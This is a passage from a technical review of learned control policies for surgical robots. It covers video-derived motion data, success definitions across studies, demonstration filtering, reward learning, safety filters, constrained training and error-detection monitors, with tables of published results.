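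Nelson and colleagues agree that error on held-out demonstrations is a poor guide to success. They screened versions of GR00T-H with a program that generates video of what a robot's movements would lead to. Such a program also needs recordings of failures, because without them it might show a bad movement turning out well. Nelson and colleagues warn that Open-H has few such recordings.

### Motion estimated from video

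Hospitals have far more surgical video than motion data. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the motion from video by adjusting a computer model of the instrument until its image matches each frame. The average position error was 6.3 mm for a needle holder and 9.5 mm for curved scissors, which seems too large for surgery.

The estimates can still be useful because the policy learns from the change between frames. If the program places the scissors 9 mm too deep in two successive frames, it still gets the movement between them right. Errors that vary from frame to frame don't cancel out.

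Chen and colleagues combined these estimates with accurate recordings from artificial models. They tested the policies on picking up a needle and cutting a clipped duct or artery. The table shows how many of 20 cuts on pig tissue succeeded, first for policies trained only on an artificial gallbladder and then for policies also trained on video. π0 is a general-purpose vision-language-action model. In the unusual cases, the duct and artery had swapped places or the tissue around them was only partly cleared.

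| Policy | Normal anatomy | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 → 14 | 3 → 10 |
| π0 | 0 → 7 | 2 → 4 |
| GR00T-H | 4 → 11 | 5 → 10 |

Adding video helped every policy on both kinds of tissue. To check whether the benefit came only from seeing realistic tissue, the researchers replaced every estimated movement with zero in the needle task. This version raised success on tissue by an average of 2.5 percentage points, compared with 16.7 when the estimated movements were included. Doubling the number of demonstrations on the artificial pad made performance on tissue slightly worse.

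The needle videos came from public collections of surgical recordings, including prostate operations. The cutting videos came from ImitateCholec, so they show the same two research assistants working on pig organs. The large gains in cutting are therefore evidence that estimated motion can train a robot, but not that the robot learned from surgeons.

Chen and colleagues counted a cut as successful only if the robot didn't hurt other tissue, which is a stricter test than whether it finished. They also stopped any attempt that looked likely to cause damage and counted it as a failure. But they counted running out of time as the same kind of failure as being about to cut the wrong tube. They report that policies without video sometimes approached the wrong tube, but don't say how often. Counting the stopped attempts separately would have produced near-miss data with almost no extra work.

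### Smooth and hesitant robots

The suture-following trial, in which a robot grasped the surgeon's thread between stitches, is more directly relevant to smoothness. One person recorded all 160 demonstrations. In the main test, *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* compared four policies over 20 attempts each and counted an attempt as successful if the gripper caught the thread.

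The paper describes π0's movement as smooth and therefore better suited to working beside a surgeon. It gives no measurement of smoothness, but it does report a related one, the time taken. π0 was the fastest, at 6.6 seconds, and the most successful, at 75%. Diffusion Policy, which builds each movement by gradually refining random noise, often stopped to adjust and took 27.8 seconds, but it still succeeded 65% of the time. ACT was steadier and faster than Diffusion Policy, at 13.8 seconds, but succeeded only 50% of the time.

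Diffusion Policy hesitated largely because its calculations took time, so a smoothness score would penalize slow computing without measuring the robot's caution.

Visual conditions mattered more than these differences in movement. Removing the blue surgical drape, which exposed the clutter around the work area, reduced π0's success to 50% and Diffusion Policy's to 10%. The most common error in the original setting was misjudging the distance to the thread.

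The assistant must also keep gentle tension on the thread, because pulling too hard could damage the tissue. The researchers didn't measure tension, because silicone doesn't respond to pulling as living tissue does. In the live trial of five-stitch rounds, the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimeters toward the gripper, so some of the robot's success there was due to the surgeon.

### What counted as success

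The studies' success rates measure different things, so a robot with a higher percentage isn't necessarily better or safer.

| Study | Who demonstrated | What counted as success | Information about possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two research assistants | All 17 steps completed | Number of corrections |
| Nelson and colleagues | Surgeons, researchers and others | Whole suture, or one step at a time | The step at which the robot failed |
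| Yee and colleagues | Surgeons | Appendix removed | Strain at the entry port, jaw position, survival |
| Chen and colleagues | Laboratory operators, plus people in videos | Needle lifted, or cut made without hurting other tissue | Dangerous attempts counted among the failures |
| *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* | One operator | Thread caught | Type of aiming error |

None of these definitions of success includes a limit on force. A robot could stretch a duct almost to tearing while placing a clip and still complete the step. Yee and colleagues' port measurement would detect some hard pushing, but an instrument can pull on tissue without straining the port.

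The rabbit study has the clearest link between practicing surgeons and a policy that operated on living tissue, but its demonstrations are short and mostly rehearsed. GR00T-H has hundreds of hours of data from real operations, where surgeons had to protect a patient, but it was tested on silicone and dead tissue. Neither study compared a policy trained on surgeons' demonstrations with one trained on laboratory staff's, so it is unclear how much surgeons' demonstrations add.

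### How close these policies are to patients

Surgeons control the movements of the robots that hospitals use today. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, classes most commercial systems as Level 0 (no autonomy). Nelson and colleagues put surgical robots at Level 1 (robot assistance), but they too describe them as almost entirely dependent on a surgeon's control.

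The Chinese University of Hong Kong's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025) reports that the university's robot also used learned policies in live-animal trials, where it held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels. The policies were trained by trial and error in a simulator, as Yee and colleagues note, so the trials aren't evidence about learning from surgeons' motion.

Krieger said the next step for SRT-H was live-animal studies, since all its tests so far had used "tissue from a butcher shop". Nelson and colleagues also want animal studies before anyone considers using GR00T-H in people. The rabbit policy has already been tested in live animals, with a surgeon choosing each phase and ready to take back control.

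## Using skill and safety signals to train robot policies

Most of the surgical policies tested so far learned by copying demonstrations, with little information about how good or safe each demonstration was. Skill scores, error labels and near misses could add that information. Researchers could use them to choose which demonstrations to copy, build a reward, set limits on the robot's movement, or raise an alarm while it works. The evidence on these uses comes mostly from simulators, robots outside surgery, and synthetic data used in place of surgeons' data.

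### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

The obvious experiment would be to train one surgical policy on highly rated demonstrations and another on poorly rated ones, then compare how often each damages tissue, but nobody seems to have published one. The networks that learned to grade suturing from high-rated or low-rated JIGSAWS trials don't test this because they never controlled a robot.

The closest surgical experiment compared demonstrators by background. Long, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained policies to pick up a needle in a simulator (*Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*). They collected 100 successful demonstrations from four medical students with robotic training, 100 from four engineering students, and 100 from a script that moved the instrument in straight lines. Each policy first copied one set of demonstrations,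 then improved by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and adjusts to earn more reward.

| | Script | Engineering students | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a demonstration | 109 steps | 117 steps | 113 steps |
| Average path in a demonstration | 11.7 cm | 12.5 cm | 12.1 cm |
| Policy's success after 2,000 practice attempts | 43% | 66% | 90% |
| Policy's success after 4,000 practice attempts | 93% | 87% | 99% |

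The script's demonstrations were the quickest and had the shortest paths, so a filter based on those two measures would have ranked them first. Yet they produced the worst policy halfway through training. In one example from that stage, the policy trained on the script missed the needle and never grasped it, while a policy trained on human demonstrations missed and tried again. The human demonstrations may include small corrections that a straight-line script lacks.

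The medical students' advantage over the engineering students is harder to interpret because, with four people in each group, one unusually good or bad demonstrator could account for much of it. Long and colleagues measured success, time and path length but left safety to future work.

Outside surgery, choosing better demonstrations can improve a robot's success rate. Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, tested this on two simulated tasks, placing a can and fitting a nut onto a peg, using demonstrations already labeled for quality from 1 to 3. Training on all the demonstrations gave an average success rate of 58%. Training on only the half with the best labels raised it to 72%, and training on only the half that scored best on an automatic measure of smoothness raised it to 74%.

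The automatic measure helped far more on a dataset recorded by 15 non-experts, where success rose from 25% to 55%, than on the other dataset, where success rose from 90.5% to 93.5%. Filtering therefore seems most useful when many of the demonstrations are bad, which may not be true of recordings by experienced surgeons.

The automatic measure also probably doesn't capture smoothness. Sojib and colleagues split the robot's position over time into slow and fast oscillations, on the theory that jerky movements contain more fast ones, but they then add up the power at every frequency. By Parseval's theorem, that total depends only on the squares of the positions and the number of readings. Putting the readings in a random order would make the motion much jerkier but leave the total unchanged.

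If the software follows the printed formula, the measure mainly penalizes demonstrations that are long or far from the origin of the coordinate system. That could still work well on the non-experts' data, because repeated attempts make a bad demonstration long. In surgery, though, it would also discard careful work. If a surgeon stopped to check something and this made the demonstration 25% longer, it would score about 56% worse, assuming the instrument stopped at a typical distance from the origin. Sojib and colleagues list "prolonged pauses" among the signs of a non-expert.

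Some methods give each demonstration a weight instead of keeping or discarding it. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observations through a Hand-mounted Demonstration Interface* (2025) gave more weight to movements that the robot could physically reproduce and showed demonstrators how feasible their movements were. Together, these changes improved success at inserting a pipette.

### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

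Demonstrations with the same outcome label, such as "task completed", can differ greatly in their value for training. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) showed this with scripted demonstrations in a simulator, all of which completed the task without a collision. Each policy learned from 30 of these demonstrations, and the table shows how often the policies succeeded.

| Demonstrations | Grasping | Inserting a peg |
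|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path varied | 10% | 12.5% |
| Angle of the gripper varied | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing varied | 2.5% | 0% |

Sun and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to give more consistent demonstrations. Ten novices practiced with a headset that displayed a corridor to move through, the right way to grip the object, and a warning when they moved too fast. Ten others practiced without these cues. Both groups then recorded new demonstrations without them.

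Policies trained on the first group's demonstrations of the practiced task succeeded 14% of the time when the demonstrations were recorded before the training, and 75% when they were recorded after it. For the other group, the success rate went from 17% to 15%. Two months later, with no further training, both groups demonstrated grasping five kinds of fruit. Policies trained on the first group's demonstrations succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 46% for the other group's.

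This is good evidence that how someone performs a task affects what a robot learns, even when every demonstration succeeds. Surgical datasets may still need varied motion, because a surgeon who takes a different path in each patient may be responding to the anatomy, and a filter for consistency would remove those responses. The theoretical work on continuous movement also supports some spread around the ideal path. The two findings are compatible if small corrections around one path help a policy learn, while switching between strategies for no visible reason makes learning harder. Sun and colleagues' later test with an obstacle fits this reading, because the trained novices demonstrated routes on both sides of the obstacle and the policies learned from their demonstrations still did better.

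Whether demonstrations count as consistent also depends on what the robot can observe. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices moved a mug into a box with a simulated robot hand. One group saw the hand as a set of dots, with only those on the thumb and index finger highlighted. This group's successful demonstrations were more consistent than those of the other two novice groups on four of five motion measures.

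A policy that observed the scene as a cloud of points succeeded 46% of the time with their data, the worst result among the novice groups. A policy that observed the positions of the dots succeeded 57% of the time with the same demonstrations, the best result. A motion score alone therefore can't rank surgical demonstrations for every robot. If a surgeon adjusts each pull to the resistance of the tissue, those adjustments may help train a policy that has a force sensor but be noise for one that doesn't.

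### Learning a reward from rankings

A robot can try to learn what makes some demonstrations better than others, instead of copying the better ones. *Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to a task in which an instrument cuts tissue with electrical heat.

Their method starts with pairs of attempts, each with a label saying which attempt is better. A neural network gives every moment of an attempt a reward, and the rewards add up to a total, *J*. The method treats the probability that attempt B is better than attempt A as:

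P(B better) = exp(*J*_B) / (exp(*J*_A) + exp(*J*_B))

If attempt A's rewards total 1 and attempt B's total 3, the network assigns an 88% probability to B being better. Training adjusts the rewards to make the given labels as probable as possible. A policy is then trained in a simulator to maximize its reward. It can outperform every attempt it learned from, because the rankings show which changes are improvements.

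A deliberately imperfect motion planner generated the attempts, and a formula, not a surgeon, ranked them by how close the instrument came to the points where the tissue was attached. The reward network was not given this formula, so the experiment tested whether it could recover a known goal from rankings. It largely did, and in two simulated tasks the policy succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 85% and almost 90% for policies trained with the formula itself.

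Policies trained on the learned rewards also did much better than policies that copied demonstrations, even flawless ones. But the reward-trained policies practiced on 450 simulated robots at once, while the copying policies didn't practice at all, so the advantage could come from the practice as much as from the rankings.

Karimi and colleagues then tested the policy on a real robot arm and beef muscle, where it succeeded in five of seven trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. In the two failures, the instrument stopped just short of its target, probably because real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue. The policy planned each movement in advance and only brought the instrument to the attachment point, where a scripted side-to-side motion did the cutting.

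The experiment contains no information about surgical caution because the formula ranked attempts by closeness to the target without accounting for the surrounding tissue. An attempt that burned tissue on the way to the target could rank first.

Surgeons could supply better rankings, and the labeling might be manageable. Ranking 30 attempts from best to worst gives 435 pairs, and the tissue task needed only 815 pairs to reach 80% success. Karimi and colleagues cite research in which untrained viewers' ratings of bench-top robotic tasks closely matched experts' ratings, which would make labels even easier to get. But an untrained viewer is much less likely to notice that an instrument is in the wrong tissue plane. The researchers left for later work how well non-experts rank attempts and how much mistaken rankings distort the reward.

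A ranking also doesn't include the reason one attempt is better. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies non-surgical robots, labels each preference with a reason and combines the learned reward with an ordinary reward for completing the task. A surgeon using such a system could prefer a longer path and mark "kept clear of the vessel" as the reason. But safety would still be one consideration among several, so the policy could sacrifice some safety for speed.

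### A reward that prefers the dangerous pass

It would be simpler to use an existing skill score from surgical training as the reward. *Implementation and Assessment of an Augmented Training Curriculum for Surgical Robotics* (2025) describes one that divides six measures of a trainee's performance by the results of one resident surgeon and takes a weighted average. Clinical consultants helped set the weights.

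Suppose a robot has to make the needle pass described earlier, where a surgeon took a 55 mm detour around a blood vessel instead of the direct 40 mm path. This time, the surgeon also stops halfway for two seconds to check where the vessel is. The needle averages 10 mm per second while moving, and each movement speeds up and slows down as smoothly as possible.

The robot's reward is based on a cost, where lower is better. The cost is the average of path length, time and dimensionless jerk, each divided by its value for the direct pass. The table also includes the detour without the pause and a 46 mm pass that stays 3 mm from the vessel. The table's jerk values omit the small amount that comes from following a curve.

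| Pass | Closest distance to vessel | Length | Time | Relative jerk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 mm | 40 mm | 4.0 s | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Intermediate | 3 mm | 46 mm | 4.6 s | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Detour without a pause | 6 mm | 55 mm | 5.5 s | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Surgeon's detour | 6 mm | 55 mm | 7.5 s | 8.7 | 3.98 |

The reward ranks the four passes in reverse order of safety. A policy trained on it would learn to skim the vessel, and would get better at skimming with more training. Most of the surgeon's penalty comes from the pause, but removing jerk from the score would not help, because the surgeon's detour would still carry a penalty of 1.63 against 1.00.

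A defender of the score could argue that it could still serve as one term in the reward, under hard limits that the robot may not break, because speed and smoothness are useful in a movement that is already safe.

A rule that the needle must stay at least 3 mm from the vessel eliminates the direct pass. The robot then chooses the intermediate pass, because the reward doesn't favor clearance beyond 3 mm. If the tissue has shifted and the vessel is 4 mm closer than the robot's map shows, the intermediate pass would go into the vessel, while the surgeon's pass would still clear it by 2 mm.

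Raising the limit to 6 mm restores the surgeon's distance but not the pause. The robot would take the detour without stopping to check whether the map was right, with a cost of 1.25. Preserving the check would require another rule, such as forbidding the needle to pass until the camera has confirmed the vessel's position. The score should then also exclude the time spent checking.

With both rules in place, the score would rank a steady 55 mm pass above a wobbly one without rewarding the robot for going closer. The reply therefore works if the limits include everything the surgeon knows about the danger. In that case, the smoothness score makes the robot more efficient but no safer, and the hard part is obtaining the limits.

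### Limits that override a policy

*SSP* (Hu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter that can enforce such limits on almost any policy. At each moment, the filter changes the policy's proposed movement only as much as needed to keep the instrument out of a forbidden zone.

For a spherical zone, the filter calculates *b*, the squared distance from the instrument's tip to the center of the sphere minus the squared radius. This is positive outside the zone and zero at its surface. The filter requires:

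rate of change of *b* ≥ −γ*b*

The number γ controls how late the filter acts. Suppose the sphere has a radius of 40 mm and γ is 10 per second. If the tip is 50 mm from the center, *b* is 900 mm², and the tip may move straight toward the center at up to 90 mm per second. The limit falls to about 10 mm per second at 41 mm from the center and to zero at the surface. The tip can still move sideways freely, so it can slide around the zone.

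The filter has to predict how the robot will respond to each command. It learns to do this from demonstrations and adds a margin for prediction errors. A second rule keeps the robot near positions that appear in the demonstrations, since predictions elsewhere are less reliable. Hu, Guan and colleagues prove that a robot that starts outside the zone will stay outside, as long as the prediction errors stay within the margin.

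They tested the filter in a simulator on four tasks, including picking up a needle and retrieving gauze, with either a sphere or a cylinder as the forbidden zone. The table shows averages calculated from their results across the eight combinations of task and zone shape. A safe success means completing the task without entering the zone.

| Policy | Attempts that entered the zone, without → with filter | Safe successes, without → with filter |
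|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning (Diffusion Policy) | 87% → 7% | 10% → 41% |
| Reinforcement learning guided by demonstrations | 69% → 0% | 24% → 77% |
| Following a set path | 87% → 3% | 6% → 68% |

The rates without the filter are high partly because the researchers put the zones in the robot's way and gave the policies no information about them.

The filter sharply reduced violations for every policy but didn't always eliminate them. In the worst case, the imitation policy still entered the zone in 18% of attempts to retrieve gauze around a cylinder. The proof doesn't cover cases where prediction errors exceed the margin. It also assumes continuous time, so a simulator or robot that updates its commands in steps can deviate from it.

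The imitation policy also completed far fewer tasks safely than the other two. It picked up the needle in 99% of attempts with no zone, but in only 12% when the filter steered it around one. The likely reason is compounding error. When the filter pushes the instrument away from the vessel, it puts the policy in positions that its demonstrations didn't cover. A policy used with a safety filter may therefore need demonstrations of how to recover from such positions.

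On a real da Vinci Research Kit, the reinforcement learning policy entered the zone in all ten trials without the filter and in none of the ten with it. Ten trials without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 31%. The researchers also ran the path-following controller on a model lung, where it steered around a sphere representing a region of blood vessels.

In all these tests, the experimenters chose the zone's position, shape and size, and the zone never moved. The filter used the demonstrations to learn how the robot moves, but not what a surgeon would avoid. The zones don't limit force, and they apply only to the instrument's tip, so the shaft could still press on something. Hu, Guan and colleagues leave detecting no-go zones from camera images to future work. Constraint inference could in principle derive zones from surgeons' detours, but it has the weaknesses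 described earlier and would have to update the zones as tissue moves.

### Penalties compared with constraints

A filter corrects a policy after training, but the safety limit can also be built into the training itself, either as a penalty that reduces the reward or as a constraint that no amount of reward can offset. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) compares the penalty with the constraint in shared control, where the operator and the robot move the same instrument with their combined force.

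The simulated instrument had to follow a straight path, go around a rigid obstacle and rejoin the path. Two of the methods, MADDPG and rMAPPO, subtracted penalties from the reward for getting too close to the obstacle or touching it. The third, the epigraph method, trained the policy on either its safety or its task performance, whichever was worse at the time, so a policy that was breaking the safety limit couldn't improve its result by going faster.

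None of the methods caused a collision when the obstacle was the sphere used in training, but their collision results differed when Zhang and colleagues replaced the sphere with a cube in a slightly different place, without retraining. These policies had trained with a simulated partner in place of the human operator.

| Method | Progress along the path | Time spent close to the planned path | Time in contact with the cube |
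|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG (penalty) | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| rMAPPO (penalty) | 96% | 30% | 1.1% |
| Epigraph (constraint) | 93% | 3% | 0% |

MADDPG avoided the cube mainly by getting stuck in front of it. rMAPPO nearly finished but hit the cube, although it had not hit the sphere. The epigraph policy got almost as far as rMAPPO without touching anything, but it took a wide detour. On a more complex hollow obstacle, the epigraph policy again had no collisions, but its typical distance from the planned path was 26 mm, compared with 8 mm for rMAPPO.

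This nearly tests the reply that rewards are acceptable under hard limits, and the result is moderately encouraging. The constrained policy didn't run along the edge of the limit as the 46 mm pass does. It was trained to keep a small safety margin, and its task reward favored staying about 10 mm from the surface. However, a 26 mm deviation could be dangerous in a patient if it took the instrument into tissue that nobody had marked as forbidden.

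Two people then steered the simulated instrument around the sphere with a hand controller, for 60 attempts in total. The epigraph policies completed all 20 of their attempts without a collision. rMAPPO completed 17 of 20 and MADDPG 19 of 20, and both had some collisions. One of the epigraph policies also had the shortest average time of the six tested, so its collision avoidance didn't slow people down.

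The study had only two operators and one obstacle, so Zhang and colleagues treat these results as evidence of feasibility. They also found that policies trained with a simulated partner often pushed against the real person. In the most extreme case, the two forces opposed each other almost all the time. In an operation, a surgeon might have to push against such an assistant to make a correct but unexpected movement.

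The researchers designed all the obstacles and distances, and the policies learned without any demonstrations. The study is therefore evidence that a constraint can work better than a penalty in an unfamiliar situation, but it does not show that the constraint can be derived from surgeons' motion. It also did not compare constraints in training with filters like SSP. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two.

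### Error detectors as robot monitors

An error detector can be trained on examples of errors alone, without the map of dangerous areas that a limit requires. In principle, a detector trained on surgeons' errors could monitor a robot and stop it when it makes a similar error. But the detector studies described earlier used recordings of people, apart from one test on a simulated robot with errors added to its commands. None of them tested a detector on a learned policy, so the detectors may not be as accurate there.

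Robots may make different mistakes from people, or make the same mistakes in a different way. The suture-following policies in *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* most often failed by misjudging the distance to the thread. A person who misses a thread usually notices and tries again, so the error shows up in the motion data as repeated opening and closing of the gripper. A policy might instead close the gripper smoothly on nothing and continue to the next movement, which a detector that uses only motion data could classify as a perfect grasp.

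False alarms are also likely. A detector that has learned to associate long, halting movements with human error could raise an alarm whenever Diffusion Policy pauses to calculate.

False alarms would be a serious problem even if the robot moved exactly like a person. Yasar and Alemzadeh's detector caught 76% of erroneous samples and flagged 27% of normal ones, on data where about half the samples contained an error. If a robot made errors in only 2% of samples, the detector would catch about 15 of the 20 errors in every 1,000 samples and raise about 265 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 18 would be real. A surgeon would soon ignore the alarms, and a robot that halted at each one would make little progress.

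The planner in Kim and colleagues' gallbladder robot comes closest to a working monitor, and it was trained partly on situations the robot got into by itself. A monitor for another policy would probably need the same kind of data, namely recordings of that policy's own failures, labeled by people who can tell which ones would have hurt a patient.
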